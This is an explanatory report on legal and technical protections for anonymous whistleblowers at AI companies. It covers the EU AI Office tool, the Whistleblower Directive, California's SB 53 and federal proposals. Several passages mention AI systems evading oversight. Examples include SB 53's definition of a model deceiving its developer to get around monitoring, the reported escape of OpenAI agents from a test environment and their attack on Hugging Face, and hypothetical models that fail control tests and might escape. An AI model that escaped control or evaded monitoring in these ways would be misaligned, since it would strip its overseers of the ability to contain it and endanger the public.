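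The simplest method is to sometimes follow the reports and otherwise choose at random. Richter and Kusner proved that, under this limit, it is hardly better than always choosing at random. With ten companies and δ at 0.1, it would pick the company with the most reports no more than 20% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Their own method adds random noise to a running count of reports about each company. It did substantially better in simulations, and it works best when one company has many more reports than any other.

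With δ at 0.1, one report can raise the chance of an inspection by at most ten percentage points, whatever method the regulator uses. That does little for a single engineer whose company plans to release a dangerous model next week. To respond reliably to that engineer's report, the regulator would have to exceed the limit, which would give the company better grounds to suspect that somebody had reported it.

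## The European Union's reporting tool for the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for companies that make the most capable models. In November 2025 the Office opened an online tool that lets people connected with these companies report breaches without giving their names. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), it was the first reporting channel of its kind in the world. AIWI had given the Office some advice on the tool's policies, so its favourable view is not entirely independent.

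The tool is an ordinary website and hides less about a source's connection than SecureDrop does. Since 2 August 2026, however, EU law has protected many of the tool's users from retaliation, including some whose employers identify them.

### Who can use it

A user of the tool needs a professional connection to an AI provider, meaning a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as people with such a connection.

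The tool covers providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and providers of AI systems that the Office supervises directly. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the second group includes systems made by the same company as their underlying model and systems inside very large platforms or search engines, such as Instagram and Google Search. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, widened this group in July 2026. It left several exceptions, including AI for law enforcement and border management, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

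*Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, lists the breaches that people can report, which concern prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. An engineer whose company hid that its model had failed nine of 14 safety tests could therefore report a suspected breach of the duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

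Whistleblowers can currently report fewer violations involving high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the duties for many of these systems to 2027 and 2028.

### Filing a report

The engineer can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The tool then provides a secure inbox, where the AI Office can ask questions and the engineer can answer them, still without giving a name. Pingen gives the Office's time limits:

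- It confirms receipt within seven working days.
- It states whether it has the power to handle the case within 14 working days.
- It gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

These are maximum times, and the Office may act sooner. But a company that plans to release a model in five working days could do so before the Office confirms that it has received the report.

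Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the law for insiders, consider it generally safer to photograph a screen using a personal device with Wi-Fi turned off than to take a screenshot on work equipment. This avoids creating a record of a screenshot, but viewing the material still leaves an entry in the access log.

A source also has to choose the right form. The Office runs two other channels, one for complaints from the public and one for companies that build products on somebody else's model, and both require a name. The European Commission explains on its page that the public complaints tool excludes breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. An engineer who used this tool by mistake would reveal their identity and might still have to refile the report elsewhere.

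### The supplier and its promises

The web address Latvijas Banka gives for the tool belongs to Integrity Line, a commercial reporting system from the German company EQS Group. PPC Land found an EQS copyright notice on the related complaints tool. EQS Group's *EQS Integrity Line* states that the company hosts the system exclusively in Germany. EQS also describes a data centre in Munich.

EQS Group also states that the platform keeps only the report, without the sender's internet address, device fingerprint (details that distinguish one device from another) or other identifying metadata. The platform encrypts reports with 2048-bit RSA keys, a standard public-key method. According to EQS Group's *The EQS Integrity Line whistleblowing hotline*, the company can never read them. These are the seller's general statements about its product, and the Commission's version may have different settings.

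Even if every statement is true, the source has to trust EQS to discard their internet address, which a SecureDrop server never receives. The source could hide their address by opening the EU tool through Tor, if the site accepts Tor connections. Neither the European Commission's page about the tool nor EQS's security page mentions Tor. EQS describes a firewall that blocks suspicious traffic patterns, and some websites' firewalls treat Tor users as suspicious.

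The tool's web address is another weakness because it begins with "ai-act-whistleblower". SecureDrop's developers advise newsrooms not to put even the word "tips" in that part of an address. If an employee opened the tool on the company's network, the employer might see exactly which service they had visited.

### What "certified encryption" establishes

When the tool opened, the Commission promised "certified encryption mechanisms" and the highest level of confidentiality, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. AIWI described the platform as ISO-certified. EQS and its data centres hold certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for how organisations manage information security, such as how they assign responsibilities and assess risks. The accounting firm PwC has audited how Integrity Line protects personal data, and outside testers regularly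 look for flaws.

This is good evidence that EQS takes security seriously, but it does little to show that a source will stay anonymous, because strong encryption can protect the text of a report without hiding its origin from the server.

EQS's public descriptions also do not make clear whether the server or the source's browser encrypts the report. If the server does, it briefly holds the text in readable form, as SecureDrop's current servers do.

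EQS stores daily backups for several years in data centres in different places. The backups protect reports from accidental loss, but copies may survive after somebody deletes the original. The encryption should keep a thief from reading them without the key.

According to AIWI, three designated staff members in the AI Office receive all the reports. They need the source's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI found these commitments promising but could not verify how they worked in practice.

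### The order of reporting

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Whistleblower Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019) to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive requires each member state to protect such people through its national legislation.

Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. Member states must encourage people to try it first if the company can deal with the problem effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. An employee may still go straight to a national authority, and a report to an EU body such as the AI Office qualifies for protection on the same terms.

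The conditions for going public are stricter. A person can do so if they have reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They can do so immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They can also go public if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

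If the engineer learned on Monday that a model able to plan attacks on power grids would go on sale on Friday, the second condition might well apply, but a court would decide that only after the engineer had taken the risk. Koivula and Koch add that member states have implemented these rules differently and often treat going public as a last resort. The Directive also does not override separate national rules protecting people who speak to the press.

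### The duty to keep the source's identity confidential

The staff who receive a report may not reveal the source's identity to anyone else without the source's explicit consent. The same applies to any information from which somebody could deduce that identity, directly or indirectly, which should include, for example, a figure that only five people had seen.

As an exception, the authority can disclose a source's identity in an investigation or court case if the law requires it and the disclosure is necessary and proportionate, for example to let the accused company defend itself. It must normally tell the source first and explain its reasons in writing. The authority cannot disclose the name of a source who never gave one, but the text of the report might still reach the company. In the AI Office's separate channel for companies that build on other companies' models, the accused party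 can get access to the file, according to PPC Land.

The confidentiality duty applies to those who handle the report. No article of the Directive expressly forbids an employer from searching its own access logs to find out who wrote a report sent to a regulator. Member states must penalise companies that hinder reporting or retaliate, and data-protection law may limit such searches. But a company could search secretly and avoid acting on the result in any way a court would notice.

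### When the employer identifies an anonymous source

The Directive still protects people who report anonymously if they are later identified and suffer retaliation. They must meet the same conditions as anyone else, including having had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the Directive covered it. An honest mistake does not remove the protection, but member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

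The AI Office accepts anonymous reports, but the European Parliament and Council left each member state to decide whether companies and national authorities must do so. An anonymous source can therefore have full protection from retaliation for a report that a national authority was free to ignore.

The rule on the burden of proof is especially useful. Suppose a company demotes the engineer two months after the report. In court, the engineer has to show only that they made the report and that the demotion harmed them. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company has to prove it had justified grounds for the demotion. Without this rule, the engineer would have to prove the manager's motive, usually from documents that the company holds.

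But an anonymous source must first prove that they wrote the report. The login details for the secure inbox or a copy of the text would probably help. Keeping either is risky, because it would also prove authorship to an employer who found it.

The rule gives much less help to a colleague whom the employer wrongly suspects of reporting. The Directive also protects colleagues who could suffer because of their connection with the source, but the presumption, as worded, applies only to someone who can show that they reported, which this colleague did not do.

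A source also has a defence against claims that they broke a confidentiality agreement or disclosed a trade secret, if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. No employment contract can remove these rights. The source is also not liable for obtaining the information, unless the way they got it was itself a crime. The engineer could copy a test report they had permission to open, but could still be prosecuted for breaking into a colleague's account to get it.

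### The change on 2 August 2026

For the tool's first eight months, the Commission warned users that the law would not protect them if their employer retaliated against them for breaking a confidentiality agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. Users relied mainly on the Office's promise of confidentiality. AIWI disagreed in part with the warning, arguing that the Directive already covered product-safety laws and that the Act was one. The Commission accepted that some reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security already qualified for protection.

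The Directive began to apply explicitly to breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, but how well this works in national courts is less certain. The Directive has an annex listing the EU laws it covers. As of May 2026, the Directive's official text listed six acts that had amended it, including the Digital Markets Act, a law on large technology platforms, but not the AI Act. A national statute that copied the annex may therefore not mention the AI Act unless the country's parliament has since added it.

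A source in that country could argue that this does not matter, because the AI Act is a regulation and applies without national legislation. An employer could reply that the detailed rights are in a directive, which generally binds private companies only through national law. Being the first to test this in court would be risky for a source.

Koivula and Koch expected some countries to make the change late. They cite a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries' laws, including in the breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. When Koivula and Koch wrote in 2025, Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had not yet designated a specialised authority to receive reports about AI.

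### An employee in California

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* points out. The AI Office can therefore investigate a Californian company that sells its model in Europe, and an employee in San Francisco can use the tool to report it.

Protection from retaliation does not extend as far. According to AIWI, it depends on whether EU law governs the person's contract. Koivula and Koch think it also covers people who work in the EU under a foreign contract.

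| Place of work | Contract | Can use the tool | EU protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | French | Yes | Yes |
| Paris | Californian | Yes | Yes, according to Koivula and Koch |
| San Francisco | French | Yes | Yes |
| San Francisco | Californian | Yes | No |

Most staff at a Californian company are presumably in the last row. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* states that the Office cannot protect workers in the United States from retaliation. If their employer identifies them, they have only whatever protection American law gives. The tool's technical weaknesses therefore matter more to them than to a colleague in Paris, who has a legal remedy if anonymity fails.

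AIWI still sees reasons for an American to use the tool, including the Office's expertise and its power to act. The Office pays no rewards. Hinck and van den Boom argue that the Commission's similar tool for the Digital Markets Act gives potential informants too little incentive to report on large technology companies. That criticism probably applies even more to someone who would get neither money nor legal protection.

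### Dangers that break no rule

The Office invites reports about breaches of the Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". An employee can therefore report a danger without first finding a provision the company has broken. AIWI expects the Office to assess such a concern and give feedback even if the reported activity turns out to be lawful.

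The right to report is wider than the legal protection. The Directive defines a breach as an act that is unlawful or that defeats the purpose of the rules. The second part covers a company that follows the letter of the Act but evades its aim, for instance by running the required tests in a way that could never reveal a problem. The definition does not cover a practice that is dangerous but outside the Act.

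For the most advanced models, the duty to reduce systemic risks is broad enough that many serious dangers would plausibly count as breaches. A fairly strong case would be the hypothetical company described by Bullock and Arnold, which releases a model with weak protections against cyberattacks. But Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive would protect someone who reports a risk arising solely from a company's internal use of a model. An employee worried about an unreleased model would need legal advice before relying on the Directive.

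### Use and enforcement so far

The Commission is not known to have published figures on how many people have used the tool, and no investigation is publicly known to have begun with a report made through it. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses the tool, because announcing that an insider had prompted a case would start a search for that insider.

The Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

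A pointed question to one company might expose a source, just as an inspection might. The Office could help protect the source by sending the same request to many companies. If it asked every provider of an advanced model for the results of all its recent safety tests, the company concerned would have little reason to suspect an insider. However, the Office would get the document it wanted more slowly and would have to read many others.

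## United States law on sources who are not named

The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector employees who report a danger. Federal statutes cover particular industries, such as railways and food processing, and particular offences, such as securities fraud. State law fills some of the gaps. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls California the most important state for AI staff, because most frontier AI developers are headquartered there.

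Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report a breach of the law. SB 53, a 2025 statute on frontier AI, also protects some employees who report a danger even if no law has been broken.

### Who SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the statute, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

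California's AI law extends whistleblower protections only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the definition leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work does not directly address these risks. An engineer who tests whether models can escape control is clearly covered, but a programmer who sees the failed results while repairing the test software may not be.

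The definition of a covered employee can also make a source easier to identify. If a company opens its anonymous channel only to covered employees, each report must have come from that small group. A channel open to all staff avoids this.

### Which dangers count

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

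- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

In discussing an earlier draft of the bill, LawAI gave the example of a model that helps terrorists make conventional explosives. The final version still does not cover that danger, however many people might die.

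Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, a company whose model could plan and carry out cyberattacks, might also fall outside the definition. A user directs the attacks, so the model may not be acting without human oversight. Bullock and Arnold put the damage at tens of millions of dollars, far below a billion, though an attack on critical infrastructure might injure more than 50 people.

The transparency rules may help in such a case. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of those risks and their results. It must also not make materially false statements about its compliance with the framework. If the hypothetical company's framework covered cyberattacks and the company lied about following it, an employee could report the lie.

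Luskin argues that employees would have to show more than a good-faith belief, and that companies would contest every qualification in court. The statute does not require the employee to be right, but a judge would still have to decide whether a belief about a billion-dollar disaster was reasonable, and experts disagree on the subject.

### Who may receive the report

SB 53 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The law does not list journalists or support organisations.

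SB 53 does not list California's Office of Emergency Services among the recipients of protected reports, although the Office must run a channel through which anyone can report a critical safety incident. An employee who chose this channel because it looked official might therefore lose the law's protection from retaliation. The Office must review reports from companies but need not review those from the public.

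### The anonymous process inside the company

Every large frontier developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must update the source monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

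A source who gave no name may have to return to an anonymous inbox six times for updates during a six-month investigation, and each visit can leave a trace. The report is also shared every quarter with senior people, who might recognise a fact in it that few others know. The exception for accused officers does not cover their friends on the board, or a head of testing who is neither an officer nor a director.

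SB 53 does not define "anonymously" or require anyone to inspect the reporting system, so it falls well short of the "verifiably anonymous process" that AI employees requested in 2024. It also does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of a report. Banking regulators have punished such attempts. In 2018, New York's Department of Financial Services fined Barclays $15 million after its chief executive tried to find out who wrote anonymous letters about a senior recruit.

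A large developer that breaks the transparency rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That penalty does not apply to the duty to provide an anonymous process, which is in a different part of the statute.

### Reports to the Attorney General

Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The office must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review of a call, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

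California's SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public-records law, so a company cannot obtain one through a public-records request. But the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the company's cybersecurity, but the list does not include the risk to the employee.

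From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines these reports. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. That may be hard if only two or three people report in a year, since even a short description of the subject could point to one company. Luskin considers the confidentiality provisions too weak for employees to feel safe.

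### What an employee can win

An employee who sues for retaliation, such as a dismissal, must first show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. European law requires less of the employee because the court presumes the link between the report and the dismissal.

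The employee can ask for a temporary order against the retaliation by showing reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage other employees from coming forward, and an appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can also recover reasonable lawyers' fees. But Luskin notes that SB 53 does not spell out back pay or damages and allows companies to require arbitration, which is normally private.

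### Reports of illegal conduct

Section 1102.5 covers employees in any job and industry. According to LawAI, it protects reports of violations of any local, state or federal law or regulation, whether made internally or to a government agency. It also bars company policies that prevent such reports, and SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees from making them. Section 1102.5's weakness for AI safety is that a dangerous act may break no law.

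SB 53 reduced that gap indirectly by making some forms of secrecy illegal. Suppose a large developer releases a model and leaves failed tests out of its required summary of catastrophic risks. The programmer who repaired the test software may not be a covered employee, but can still use section 1102.5 to report the omission as a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who are not covered.

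Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to retaliate because it believes that an employee has disclosed information or may do so. This can help a colleague whom the company wrongly suspects. SB 53 forbids retaliation "for disclosing" information, so it less clearly covers someone who disclosed nothing.

### Enforcement and federal pre-emption in 2026

No lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower provisions is publicly known. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's AI agents escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws on its title page.

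According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It allegedly responded to subpoenas with mostly public information and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had been transparent and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. If the state's account is right, an insider who could identify the relevant documents would be very useful to the state. The open investigation also gives such a person some cover, because OpenAI would expect further questions even if no insider had talked.

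SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. In June 2026 two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would restrict state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override three states' laws on frontier developers, though the draft has its own whistleblower protections.

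The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reported that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

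Section 1102.5 is a general employment law, so it would probably survive either proposal. But if a federal law overrode SB 53's transparency rules, breaking them would no longer be illegal under state law, and section 1102.5 would stop protecting people who reported violations unless federal law contained similar rules. According to Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, the AI company xAI has already sued to block two other state laws, California's on training data and Colorado's AI Act. No similar challenge to SB 53 is publicly known.

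### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. It would also cover security weaknesses that could let a foreign country or anyone else steal a company's models. According to Bullock and Arnold, the report would have to go to an appropriate official or someone inside the company. The bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, and it would not protect disclosures to the media.

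The bill would bar companies from using contracts to make employees give up these rights. Grassley's announcement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, lists reinstatement, back pay and compensation among the remedies.

The bill went to a Senate committee, and wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) records no vote on it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Neither version is known to have become law.

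Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill the strongest of the current proposals, but they think it does not address some of the pressures that keep AI staff quiet. They prefer its test of danger to SB 53's, and note that federal courts have not required a catastrophe before someone can speak. They give the example of a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and told the government. A covered employee might have qualified for protection under SB 53, but only with good reason to expect more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 casualties, a threshold the federal bill does not have.

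Sayidali and colleagues say that most states protect only reports of legal violations, and name New York as the exception. LawAI identifies another exception, Illinois, which protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. An AI worker in Chicago may therefore have better protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law than a colleague in San Francisco whose job is outside safety.

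### Anonymous tips about securities violations

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepts anonymous tips about breaches of securities law and pays for some of them. A source who wants a reward without giving a name at the start has to use a lawyer:

1. The source completes the SEC's tip form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer.
2. The lawyer checks the source's identity, keeps the signed form and submits the tip without the name.
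3. The SEC sends any questions to the lawyer.
4. If the resulting case brings more than $1 million in penalties, the source can apply for 10% to 30% of the money collected. The SEC must learn and verify the name before it pays.

The SEC may not disclose information that could reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity, with exceptions such as when it must give evidence to a defendant in a public case. By mid-2025 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. SEC rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that the company's agreements broke those rules.

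A company can violate securities law by misleading investors about a danger to the public, for example by telling them that a model passed tests it had failed, but the danger alone is not a violation. The tip programme covers private companies as well as listed ones, because both sell shares to investors.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, the Associated Press reported. The listing gave its American staff rights under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Google's American staff already had these rights because its parent company, Alphabet, is listed.

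The audit committee of a listed company must give employees a way to submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. The requirement does not cover AI safety. An engineer could use the channel to report that Anthropic had hidden a large liability from its auditors, but a failed safety test would normally be outside its scope.

The Act's protection from retaliation is broader. It covers employees who report suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. If the company retaliates, the employee generally has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor. The company cannot use an agreement signed in advance to force the dispute into arbitration. Luskin lists reinstatement with seniority, back pay with interest and special damages among the remedies.

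A stock market listing also gives staff more public statements to compare with what they know. Anthropic now has to report regularly to investors, and a false account of its safety testing in one of those reports could be securities fraud if it mattered to investors. But if its filings honestly warn that its models may escape control, an employee who reports exactly that danger has not reported fraud.

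### Trade secrets

A report about a model may contain trade secrets, such as how the company trained it. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The disclosure can be indirect, so a lawyer may pass on an anonymous report.

The immunity applies only if the person acts "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". LawAI concludes that it does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 prohibits retaliation and restrictive contracts but contains no such immunity. A covered employee who sends the Attorney General a document about a lawful danger may therefore be protected from dismissal but still face a trade-secret claim. A court might treat that claim as retaliation, but the employee would first have to defend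 against it.

### Why anonymity can weaken a retaliation claim

A dismissal can be retaliation for a report only if the employer knew or suspected that the worker made it, so courts normally require evidence of that knowledge or suspicion. The Department of Labor's rules for Sarbanes-Oxley complaints accept either one. In *Reich v. Hoy Shoe* (1994), a federal appeals court likewise held that an employer could be liable for dismissing a worker it only suspected of complaining to the workplace-safety agency.

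An employee who reports openly can usually prove with an email that the company knew about the report. If a company secretly identifies an anonymous source and then dismisses them for "poor performance", the source has to prove both that they made the report and that the company suspected them.

The company's own investigation may prove that it suspected the employee. If security staff searched the access logs and produced a list of names, the list shows whom they suspected. The employee can demand the list during a lawsuit, unless the court dismisses the case first.

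A pattern of dismissals can also be evidence of retaliation. Suppose a company lays off 10% of its staff, and four of the 12 people who knew about a suppressed test lose their jobs. If the layoffs had nothing to do with the test, and each person had an independent 10% chance of being chosen, four or more of the 12 would be laid off only about 2.6% of the time. Such a pattern would support a claim of retaliation against the group. It would be much weaker evidence if the 12 worked on the same team and the company had closed the team to save money.

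A source can preserve proof of authorship by leaving a signed, dated copy of the report with a lawyer, much as the SEC's procedure requires. This is safer than keeping a copy at home. If the source later learns that the company is close to identifying them, the lawyer can tell the company in writing who made the report. The company can then no longer deny knowing the source's identity, but the source has given up anonymity. The letter will not help much if older documents show that the company had already decided to dismiss the source. A source who sues over the dismissal will usually have to do so under their real name.

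### An example with a regulator and a journalist

Suppose a safety engineer in San Francisco learns that their employer plans to give a new model wide access to the company's internal computers. The model has failed nine of 14 tests of whether it stays under human control. The company has lied to nobody and has followed its published framework, which lets managers accept such results. Assume the plan breaks no other law. The engineer reasonably believes that the model could escape and cause several billion dollars in damage.

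An engineer who tests an AI model calls the Attorney General's hotline without giving a name. SB 53 protects the engineer from retaliation for the call, because testing the model is part of the job and the feared damage is large enough. Neither Section 1102.5 nor the federal trade-secret immunity applies, because there is no violation to report. Lacking that immunity, the engineer would be safer describing the test results without revealing how the model works.

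If the programmer from the earlier example had made the same call, neither Californian statute would clearly apply. Courts can also penalise employers for dismissals that violate an established public policy. Luskin thinks this rule gives Californian AI employees significant rights, but LawAI warns that even a lawyer often cannot predict how a court will apply it.

Two weeks later the company has not changed its plan, and the engineer describes the tests to a journalist. SB 53 does not protect this disclosure, even if the danger is imminent. The federal bill would not protect the engineer either, because it does not cover disclosures to the media. European law does sometimes protect people who go public about an imminent danger.

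| Recipient | Lawful catastrophic danger, covered employee | Lawful catastrophic danger, other employee | Legal violation, any employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager able to correct it | SB 53 | No clear statutory protection | Section 1102.5 |
| Attorney General | SB 53 | No clear statutory protection | Section 1102.5 |
| Journalist | None under SB 53 | None under SB 53 | None under section 1102.5 |

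Talking to the journalist also weakens the protection for the earlier call to the Attorney General. If the company identifies the engineer as the newspaper's source, it can say it dismissed them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. It would have to prove that it would have dismissed the engineer even without the call, but clear evidence of the leak would make that much easier. To claim protection, the engineer would have to admit making the call, and if the newspaper's account resembles what they told the Attorney General, that admission might help the company prove the leak.

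### Court orders to identify a source

If the company can't identify the engineer, it can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for subpoenas to people or companies that may have the engineer's name. In *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008), a California appeals court required a company executive to produce evidence supporting her legal claim before she could unmask someone who had insulted her on a message board. She couldn't, so the poster stayed anonymous. An AI company might pass this test more easily if a newspaper had printed part of a confidential document.

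The newspaper has stronger protection. California's shield law prevents courts from holding journalists in contempt for refusing to name a source. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple was trying to find out who had leaked details of an unreleased music product to two websites. The appeals court held that the shield law covered the websites and that Apple had not shown it had no other way to find the leaker. It also held that federal law barred Apple from using a civil subpoena to make the websites' email provider disclose the contents of emails.

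The same federal law protects records about an account less strictly than the contents of messages. A provider may have to give a company the subscriber's name or the IP addresses used to log in. These records could identify a source who wrote to the newspaper from a personal email account. A subpoena for a SecureDrop server's records would not produce a subscriber's name or login addresses.

Journalists have less protection from federal investigators. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not excuse reporters from testifying before a grand jury about crimes they had witnessed or heard about from sources. Investigators may also take a reporter's devices, as the FBI did when it searched Hannah Natanson's home in 2026.

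Someone could also go to court to demand the Attorney General's records. California's Evidence Code lets public bodies refuse, in some circumstances, to name a confidential informant who reported a violation of the law. It does not clearly cover an engineer who reported a danger that broke no law. Even if the Attorney General's office never had the engineer's name, a court might order it to hand over the text of the report or a recorded phone number.

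## Companies' own reporting channels and the dismissals at OpenAI

An employee who sees a danger can usually report it to the employer first. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required every large frontier developer to give its safety staff an anonymous channel for such reports. The law lets each company design its own channel, and outsiders know little about how these channels work in practice. More is known about a dispute at OpenAI over three safety researchers, whom the company dismissed in October 2026. They had dealt with outside experts under their own names.

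### Which companies publish their policies

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* A few months earlier, insiders had complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop such reports. In December 2025 Anthropic was about to publish its own policy. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would do the same.

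SB 53 sets a minimum that should apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of their size, whatever their policies promise.

| Question | Minimum under SB 53 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Can a report be anonymous? | Yes, for employees responsible for the gravest risks | Yes, through a hotline opened in 2024 |
| Who handles it? | The company decides | Its legal team, as of December 2025 |
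| Do directors see reports? | Yes, at least once a quarter | Same duty |
| Does the company publish outcomes? | Not required | No commitment as of December 2025 |

Publishing a company's whistleblowing policy gives a source some protection. If the policy is only on the company's internal website, the access log will record who read it in the week before a report arrived. An employee can read a public policy at home on a personal device.

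### The campaign for openness

AIWI, the organisation behind Third Opinion, launched a campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event in Washington in July 2025, asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and, ideally, regular figures on the number of reports they received and their outcomes. Whistleblowing groups, AI organisations and scholars supported the campaign. At that time, five of the six companies AIWI had examined published no policy, although all six said they had internal channels and protected the people who used them. AIWI pointed out that companies in other industries, such as Tata Steel and the chip-equipment maker ASML, published theirs.

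Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that one AI company had answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

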